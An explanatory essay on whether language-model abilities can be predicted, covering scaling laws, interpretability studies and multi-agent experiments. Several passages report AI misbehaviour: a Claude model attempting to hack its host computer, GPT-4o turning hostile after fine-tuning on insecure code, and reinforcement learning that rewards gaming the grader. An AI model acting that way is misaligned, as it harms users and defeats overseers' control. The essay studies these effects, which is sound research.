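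A jump in performance between two sizes can be partly luck. Suppose the chance of success is 30 per cent at one size and 60 per cent at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size will see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6), and may conclude that the larger size was needed.

Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took the existing model Qwen2.5, replaced part of its top layers with random numbers, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up a tenth of the text, the copies with half a billion parameters fell into two clusters. Some could not produce answers in the multiple-choice format, and the others scored at chance or better. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better.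 The split mainly reflected whether a copy relearned the format after the damage, so it does not show how much large models would vary if developers trained them from scratch.

Training can be extremely sensitive to the starting weights. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth can have as much effect as replacing all of them. This resembles the box of air, in which the gravity of one distant electron soon changes the path of every molecule but does not change the pressure. A developer may be able to forecast a model's loss closely but give only a probability that it will have a particular ability.

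### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities using only models that still scored at chance. Their method relies on *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of one task:

1. They took copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. None could do the task to any useful degree from a few examples in the prompt.
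2. They fine-tuned the copies on different numbers of examples, D. With more examples, the ability appeared in weaker copies, which had a higher loss.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss at which the ability appears, E = k(log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. They extended the formula down to the few examples that go in a prompt. This gave the loss at which a model should manage the task without fine-tuning.

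Snell and colleagues then compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. The forecasts worked up to 4.3 times ahead in computation for MMLU and 3.9 times for mathematical word problems, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common sense. The larger models already existed, so the predictions were not blind, but the fit did not use those models' results. Snell and colleagues also predicted that a larger version of Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this, because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

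OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. That is a much larger gap than four times, but those smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside individual models during training for signs that they were about to gain *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what came next the first time. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and they gained the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. Part of each network began to attend to the previous token typically 975 steps (about 15 per cent of the training) before the ability appeared. Earlier researchers had identified this as a step towards induction. The models gained the ability in almost exactly the order in which they showed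 this sign. An alarm based on the loss gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe then set a rule in advance that predicted a window of 300 steps, and tested it blind on new models. It was right for all 10 models with a different design and for 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But in a language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons, the rule gave a false alarm for all ten models that had no chance of learning induction. Howe had to add a second sign, based on the model's behaviour, to remove these errors. The gap of 975 steps also more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step.

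These are the best forecasts of a sudden ability so far, but the models were tiny and Howe already knew how the ability works. Developers rarely know this about the abilities that concern them most.

### How often the trends hold

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how regularly models improved on 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), a study of 104 models. Performance on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, followed a simple curve as the loss fell. Sudden jumps were only one of the patterns among the other 28. On some tasks models got worse, on others they got better and then worse, and on others the results were too noisy to show a trend.

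The pattern for a task can also change with the experiment. On one common-sense test, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices. An irregular curve may therefore reflect how researchers ran the test rather than the ability itself. Lourie and colleagues say that their finding applies to current practice and that better methods might overcome the problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy often follows simple laws in controlled experiments, but that these laws break down in realistic settings, partly because further training after the main run can change a model's abilities a great deal.

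Even the scaling laws for loss depend on careful experiments. Two influential studies disagreed about whether developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its data or at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that researchers often miss the law in small models because they train the models badly. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the results on one with 268 million. With 4 combinations of training settings per size, they saw no law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, and the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 8 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28 per cent at 134 million. Some failures to extrapolate may therefore come from poorly trained small models rather than from anything new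 in the large ones. But Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation magnifies small errors, however well researchers tune the models.

### Sharp, unforeseen and unforeseeable

Wei and colleagues called these jumps phase transitions. That comparison conflates the claims that the change is sharp, that nobody predicted it, and that nobody could have predicted it.

Physicists can test whether a transition is sharp by comparing samples of different sizes, because a true phase transition happens over a narrower range of temperature in a larger sample. An ordinary scaling curve has only one model per size, so it can't be used for this test, but Du and colleagues plot performance against loss for several sizes. Their curves lie on top of one another, so the bend at a loss of 2.2 does not appear to get sharper as models grow. Performance also improves gradually once loss falls below 2.2, more like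 the magnetism of cooling iron, which grows from zero, than like water turning to steam.

A closer parallel in physics to Zhao and colleagues' two clusters is a small magnet in a weak field, which points almost entirely up or almost entirely down. Strengthening the field gradually changes the odds of each direction. Physicists can calculate those odds from the forces between the magnet's atoms, but Zhao and colleagues had to train hundreds of models to find the odds of each cluster.

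People failed to foresee some of these abilities, as the Word in Context test shows, but this reflects what they knew at the time. Experimenters also found superconductivity before anyone predicted it, and physicists later explained it. An ability isn't emergent just because it is surprising. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network also forms a new coarse-grained description.

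The claim that the abilities are unforeseeable is the hardest to defend. Havlík considers it practically impossible to predict when a network will gain an ability, but Snell and colleagues and Howe have done so in particular cases. They knew which ability to look for, though, and nobody can fit a curve to an ability without first thinking to test it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give a language model any input, so some of its abilities may stay unknown until somebody happens to try them.

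Physicists can predict a material's exponents near a critical point from its dimension and symmetry alone. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which tasks have a threshold or where it lies. The value of 2.2 is specific to one collection of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so it is more like a critical temperature, which differs between materials, than a critical exponent.

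### More parts, or different ones

These experiments vary the number of components in a model but do not derive its behavior from those components. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by extrapolating from smaller models, not from the arithmetic that each unit performs. The prediction's success therefore does not support the constructionist hypothesis, and a failed extrapolation would not count against it. For example, extrapolating from smaller sizes fails to predict that the magnetic lattice changes state beyond 84 sites, even though that threshold follows from the lattice's parts. For most abilities of language models, researchers have only the trend across sizes to predict from.

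Making a language model larger also differs from making a magnet larger, which adds atoms of the same kind with the same forces between them. Developers train a larger language model separately, often on more text, so its weights are different throughout. A new ability could come from the extra parameters, the extra text or the longer training. In Du and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model that reached the same loss as a larger one did about as well on the tests.

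## Explaining trained neural networks from their parts

Developers know all of a trained network's weights and rules, but they lack an account of what the weights do that people can understand and use to predict the network's responses to new inputs without running it. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such accounts by working out what individual units, or groups of them, compute.

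### A network that adds by rotation

The most complete success involves simple arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network had about 226,000 weights. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

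By studying the weights, they worked out how the trained network adds two numbers a and b:

1. It places each number on a circle by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, which are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two positions using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

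3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 if c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for the five values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single value of k would not separate the answers well. For 60 + 70 and k = 14, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. Adding the scores for all five values of k, with equal weight, gives 17 a total of 5 and 25 a total of 1.4.

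Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network perform much worse. Keeping only the parts that belong to the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the part of the output that the account describes performs better than the full output.

The choice of frequencies resembles a broken symmetry. Relabeling every number a as 5a modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct but changes each frequency into a different one. Nothing in the task therefore favors 14 over any other value of k. The random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs must have determined the frequencies.

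### What happened before the jump

The network's ability to add also appeared suddenly. After about 1,400 passes through the data, the network had memorised its training pairs but still did badly on new ones. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late jump *grokking*.

To see what had changed in the meantime, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. Both measures changed steadily between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs stayed almost the same. The network was building the rotation method alongside its memorised answers. Training also included *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks the weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does. The jump came in the last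 phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

The sharp change therefore had a gradual cause, but this did not make it predictable. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have used the measures to forecast the jump in that run. They wrote that they had no general theory of when such jumps happen. Howe's later forecasts of induction did better because they relied on a sign that can be measured during training.

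Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed at first to have no such simple explanation, because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the problem to the choice of coordinates. Modulo 113, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 7 is 3⁸ and 81 is 3⁴, their product is 3¹², which is 2. Multiplying numbers means adding their exponents, and in terms of these exponents the network again uses only a few frequencies. A network can therefore look complicated just because researchers have analyzed it in the wrong variables.

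Researchers have also tried to apply the explanation. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes networks with less freedom to memorise, which the researchers expected to skip the memorising phase and learn the rotation method directly.

### The board inside an Othello network

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that legality depends on discs across the whole board, not just on the previous move. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained to continue lists of random legal moves. It was never given the rules or a board, yet more than 99 per cent of the moves it predicts are legal.

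Researchers searched OthelloGPT's activity for a representation of the board using *probes*, simple formulas fitted to read a fact from the activity of a network's units. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. The first researchers tried to read whether each square was black, white or empty, and probes that used only weighted sums were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Nanda and others then tried to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and weighted sums were over 99 per cent accurate from the middle of the network onwards. Editing this internal representation of the board also changed which moves the network predicted.

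Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found a representation of the board in all of them. However, a network may contain information it does not use. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a network with one layer encodes the board, but only deeper networks use this information to predict moves.

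Other researchers have argued that OthelloGPT's method is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rough local rules. One of its neurons follows the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule covers one small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write a single rule for all squares and directions. It is also sometimes wrong, and other neurons have to correct it.

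Singh and colleagues tried to find such rules automatically by describing each neuron with a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the game. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76 per cent of cases. The tenfold difference suggests they had found the right neurons. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

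The board model and the bag of heuristics are compatible, because a network can use clumsy rules to work out an accurate board. The board is enough to predict OthelloGPT's usual moves, but predicting its rare mistakes probably requires the clumsy rules as well. The researchers knew to look for a board because they knew Othello, whereas nobody has a complete list of what to look for in a language model.

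### Tracing computations in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model that represents its activity as a combination of a few *features* chosen from millions. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers could then graph which features activated which others for a given prompt.

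When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, which led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found that Claude computed 36 + 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit.

The swap from Texas to California is a good test because the graph predicts the result. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph covers a single prompt. Krakauer and colleagues quote the researchers' remark that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Such a graph would explain the model in terms of its parts, but it might be no easier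 to follow than the weights.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 overview of the field, describes a newer method called the Jacobian lens. It finds the patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word. Asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, Claude internally activated "France" without writing it. When researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude answered with the yuan. For a typical concept, though, these patterns account for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in how the model represents it.

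Labels on features can also lead to wrong predictions. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on while features for security risks and unsafe code were active. According to Astral Codex Ten, suppressing those features made the model more aggressive, not safer as one might expect from the labels. The features had apparently helped it recognise and avoid dangerous actions.

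### The complex-systems objection

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that this whole approach is probably a mistake, for reasons close to Anderson's:

1. Large networks are complex systems, with countless weak connections between huge numbers of parts.
2. Scientists study other complex systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, do not follow every molecule of air.
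3. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a person can take in only a short explanation. If a short explanation were enough, the model could be far smaller.
4. A shorter explanation leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Their AI Frontiers article also lists disappointing results. One method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, but its results barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In another study, researchers found what seemed to be the role of a neuron in a language model, but the neuron no longer seemed to play that role when they used different text. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a model with 70 billion parameters, but these neurons did the task less well when its format changed slightly.

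The third step is too quick, because a network can be much larger than its task requires. The addition network had some 226,000 weights, yet a formula with five frequencies describes nearly everything useful that it does. The argument is stronger for language models, which also store a vast number of separate facts. No short formula contains the capitals of all the world's countries. A short account might still explain how a model looks up a capital, just as Maxwell explained pressure without listing the speeds of the molecules.

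The fourth step is harder to answer. OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board predicts its usual moves but not its mistakes, and people who worry about AI safety care a great deal about rare mistakes.

Some critics go further and suspect that an AI agent interacting with its surroundings is computationally irreducible, meaning that people can only find out what it will do by running it. Even if they are right, coarse predictions might still be possible, as they were for Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata.

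The bottom-up approach still has supporters. A month before the article appeared, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for more work on it and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He noted that AI systems can predict DNA and protein sequences without giving people any biological insight, and thought interpretability could help provide it. AlphaFold likewise predicts protein shapes without providing that insight.

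Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right parts to study. Most work on features assumes *superposition*, meaning that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputed this in a 2026 essay. According to Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata examined a model with about 32 billion parameters and judged that 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job, while 2 to 4 per cent looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa describes the claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, large networks may be easier to explain from their parts than critics believe.

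Many groups have lowered their aims. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind gave less priority to *sparse autoencoders*, the main tool for finding features, after these did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams using such tools on the same model got different maps, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. The field has since turned to a mixture of partial tools, including a second AI model that learns to describe the first one's activity in plain English. This may help catch a model misbehaving, but the second model is as hard to understand as the first.

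### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, also want descriptions above the level of neurons. They hold that a network shows emergence only if a coarse-grained description can predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

They also distinguish two sources of order. In *knowledge-out* systems such as crystals, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce structure that nobody designed. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure. In *knowledge-in* systems, which include brains, economies and language models, the structure comes from a complicated environment that adjusts each part separately.

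This distinction changes what it means to know the parts. Someone who understands one silicon atom in a quartz crystal understands all the others. The units in a network also follow much the same rule, but that rule is the same whether the network adds or plays Othello, just as the same transistors can run any program. The adding network and the Othello network differ in their weights. The rule and the weights together determine what a model does, so our inability to deduce a language model's abilities from the rule for one unit is no evidence for emergence.

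Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence:

- a new organisation that appears as the number of parts grows
- a rapid or abrupt change
- a compressed internal description
- a new "alphabet" for representing regularities
- success on different tasks.

The addition network is a good test of this list. While it was memorising, its internal details matched the details of its data, which Krakauer and colleagues consider the opposite of emergence. Later it had a compressed description and an alphabet of sines and cosines, and it added new pairs correctly, although they belonged to the same task. The network changed in these ways without gaining any units.

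It also shows a weakness in the view. Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it into the network. Training rewarded correct sums, but the data contained nothing about circles or rotation, so training can target an ability without targeting the method behind it. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that OthelloGPT's internal board affects its moves. That seems too sceptical, because researchers changed the predicted moves by editing that board.

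Havlík argues instead that the abilities of neural networks are genuinely emergent and that people cannot derive them from the activity of the neurons. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, but an ability such as recognising cats is spread across the whole network. In a traditional program, by contrast, anyone can trace the steps, and Havlík calls the execution "fully predictable". Havlík concludes that the developers of neural networks have achieved "creation without understanding".

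The phrase fits how developers work, but the contrast with traditional programs is weak. Anyone can trace the steps of a trained network too, and Havlík accepts that a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, unless someone adds randomness on purpose. Traditional programs aren't fully predictable either, since no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will stop. Havlík also holds that translating what a network has learned into logical rules is generally impossible. Researchers have done this completely for addition and partly for Othello, so the difficulty seems to vary with the task.

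### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 discovery made the search for higher-level variables more urgent. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

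Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but this time the users requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. What the code implied about its writer apparently mattered more than the code itself. Before publishing, they had asked other researchers to guess the results of such experiments. The researchers' blind predictions clearly failed, although anyone with access to the model could have run the experiment.

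OpenAI researchers later compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after similar training. They found a few features that they interpreted as *personas*, or types of character. The most important was active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. The researchers could also use this feature to predict whether a model would be misaligned. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the misalignment.

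A persona is a good candidate for the kind of variable that Krakauer and colleagues require. A single number for the persona helps to explain a model's answers about code, politics and personal advice, without describing the neurons behind each answer. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* places persona features between a model's inputs and the lower-level features that determine each token. The compression is real, since training on one narrow task changed behaviour in many areas through the same few features.

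But researchers found the persona features only after the surprising result. The features help predict what a model will do now, but not which persona new training data will strengthen. A full effective theory would also need a rule for how these variables change.

Betley has since argued, in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), that the field needs better concepts. The paper proposes describing models in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence a model's actions and that training can strengthen or weaken. Betley hopes that concepts that match how training works will also be better for prediction.

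### Theories that start from training

Much recent work on this concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. This training changes the model's tables of weights, and the change to each table is itself a table of numbers. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that nearly all the improvement in reasoning came from a part of this change in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one number for its column. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, that part can be described with about 8,000 numbers instead of almost 17 million.

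This part of the change alone recovered over 99 per cent of the improvement. It also grew roughly in a straight line during training, so Cai and colleagues could extrapolate the final weights from an early stretch. This made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96 per cent of the reasoning performance, but it does not predict which new habits the model will acquire along the way.

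Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, now focuses mainly on such habits. It used to concentrate on testing existing models, but wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* that these tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. In it, van der Weij and colleagues measure the separate pressures that training puts on a trait, without first working out which neurons produce it. Biologists can similarly study how natural selection spreads a trait before they know its genes.

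The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same task, a trick that works only on that task can be rewarded every time. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be rewarded in only 10 rounds, while a general strategy can be rewarded in all 1,000. One general strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and provide it, even if the user intended something else.

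*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, calls for a "physics of RL dynamics" and uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking takes over during training. In the model, reward-seeking takes over even if it is rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety this requires. Plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line, which indicates an approximate power law. Physicists find similar power laws near phase transitions. Other researchers have used geometry to predict that training moves in steps from simple strategies that do badly to complex ones that do well, and have confirmed this for agents in a simple grid world.

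The evidence from large models is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that one OpenAI model became more inclined to please its grader as its reinforcement learning progressed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment in December with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in size, data and training, so both results could be right. The toy model does not specify how much variety a real model needs, so nobody could have used it to predict the result for Olmo.

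## Groups of AI agents compared with their members

Groups of AI agents allow an unusually direct test of whether knowing the parts lets us predict the whole. An *agent* here is a copy of a language model that reads about its situation and chooses what to do. Researchers can test one agent alone thousands of times, then put many identical copies together and see whether the group behaves as they would predict from the individual tests. Each part is an entire model, so the test doesn't depend on understanding the neurons inside it.

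### The naming game

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of the same model play a *naming game*. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name, usually a single letter, from a list in shuffled order. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its own last five games. The instructions described a two-player game and never mentioned a group, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair.

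For each of the four models, groups of agents settled on a single shared name from ten options. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within 15 rounds, where a round is 24 games, or about two per agent. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on one name, at a similar speed.

The agreement among the AI agents was predictable, because physicists had studied the naming game with very simple artificial agents since 2006. Their model closely reproduces how the AI agents reach agreement. Ashery and colleagues describe the agreement on one name as a case of broken symmetry.

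Ashery and colleagues had agents choose between two names, Q and M. They first tested agents with empty memories, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models, and found no statistically significant preference in any model. They then ran 40 groups of each model, and the name that won was surprising. They also measured how many *committed* agents, which always use the rival name, it takes to overturn an established name.

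| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 1 in 48 | 6 in 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | none | 10 in 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 in 24 | 5 in 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 11 in 24 | 16 in 24 |

Individual Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less than half the time, yet every group settled on it. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since 40 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly about 8 per cent of the time. The strength of the bias also depends on the names. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, only 24 of 40 settled on F.

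The share of committed agents needed to change what a group agreed on ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

### How a group acquires a bias

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 game by game. Agents repeated their name 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched to their partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. These habits barely favoured either name, and in the second game the agents still had no significant preference.

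The difference appeared in the third game, mainly among agents that had failed twice. An agent that had played M and then Q, while its partners played Q and then M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters were swapped, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time on average.

A simplified game shows how such a tilt can take over a group. Suppose a share x of a large group uses M, and everyone meets one partner at a time. Agents that match keep their name. After a mismatch, each agent picks M with probability 0.55. The share using M after the next meeting is

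x′ = x² + 2x(1 − x) × 0.55 = x + 0.1x(1 − x)

The first term counts agents in meetings where both used M, and the second counts agents that pick M after a mismatched meeting. Starting from an even split, M's share is 52.5 per cent after one meeting, 73 per cent after ten, 89 per cent after twenty and 98 per cent after forty. If the tilt appears only from the third meeting, M reaches each of these shares two meetings later.

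If agents picked M with probability 0.5 instead, the formula would give x′ = x. A very large group would stay evenly divided, while a small one would come to agree by chance, with either name equally likely to win. So a group can form a convention without bias, but it needs a bias to form the same one every time.

Testing agents slightly longer would not have revealed the bias. In the second game, Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q, so anyone extrapolating from it would have predicted the wrong winner.

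### Whether the agents had read about the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be repeating what they learned in training, which probably included research on such games. When Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's rules to 14 models, most classified it as a coordination game and recommended that players repeat a successful choice.

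In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli report that every model they asked described itself as playing a single opponent. If agents had stuck with their first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would never have agreed. The reply adds that recognising the game doesn't explain why groups favour particular names.

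The objection is a good reason not to treat these groups as evidence about how human conventions began. It matters less for prediction, because whatever an agent learned in training is part of that agent, and the tests of single agents still did not reveal what the group would do.

### Predicting the group from a complete test

Those tests covered only agents with empty memories. With two names and a memory of five games, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), the same research group measured the probability that the model would choose each name in every state. They then simulated groups using only these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of groups of real models.

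Flint and colleagues compared single agents with groups, using four models and eleven pairs of words, and found that interaction could strengthen a bias, create one or reverse it. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that could reach agreement settled on the same word.

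For very large groups, Flint and colleagues didn't even need to simulate individual agents. They used mean-field theory, in which xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σ xᵢxⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The first term removes agents that leave state k. In the second, Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The equation explains which word a group settles on and why large Llama groups never agreed on "old" or "young".

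The group's behaviour therefore follows from its members' behaviour, as long as the tests cover how the members respond to one another. Broad would have counted such tests as knowledge of the parts, so the group's bias isn't emergent by his definition.

Researchers also need to know which agents can meet. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same tables for up to 100,000 agents connected in different ways. Of 42 combinations of model and words that always led to agreement, 40 had the same usual winner on every network, while the usual winner in the other two depended on the network. Groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95 per cent of the time when each agent had only four fixed partners. On a network with a few highly connected agents,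 the typical committed minority needed was 3 per cent if it occupied those positions, 16 per cent if placed at random and 35 per cent if it occupied the least connected positions.

### Agents that follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents that see everybody's current opinion before choosing between two meaningless options. Let m be the share supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

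P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The same formula describes a spin in the mean-field model of a magnet. β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and below β = 1 the group has no lasting majority. For all N agents to agree within a reasonable time, β has to exceed about ½ ln N, which is 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000.

For most models, β falls as the group grows, until complete agreement becomes practically impossible. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that this happens at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. Someone who measured β in a group of ten and assumed it stayed the same would usually overestimate the ability of larger groups to agree.

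In other settings, agents can fail to agree. In a game where agents had competing preferences between two colours, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) found that most open models could not agree unless they could communicate with the whole group. Talking only to neighbours usually made agreement harder.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes a rule for when a simple model can replace a large group of agents. If all N agents react to one shared number, such as an inflation rate, the error from treating them as identical average agents shrinks as 1/√N. If they react to their own neighbours or communities, the error may stop shrinking. Itkin compared this rule with eight published simulations. A simulated economy of language-model households had appeared to reproduce Okun's law, which links unemployment to output. Itkin found that the same pattern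 appeared even when the households made no meaningful decisions, because it followed from the simulation's accounting.

### Teams with a task

Coordination can also require agents to behave differently from one another. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 1, the total rises by 10 and may overshoot. Telling agents to think about what the others might do made the groups more stable, but groups did better only when their members were both coordinated and different from one another.

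*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that, across 12 tasks, groups of AI agents achieved more of their business goals than the same model working alone, but followed behaviour guidelines less closely.

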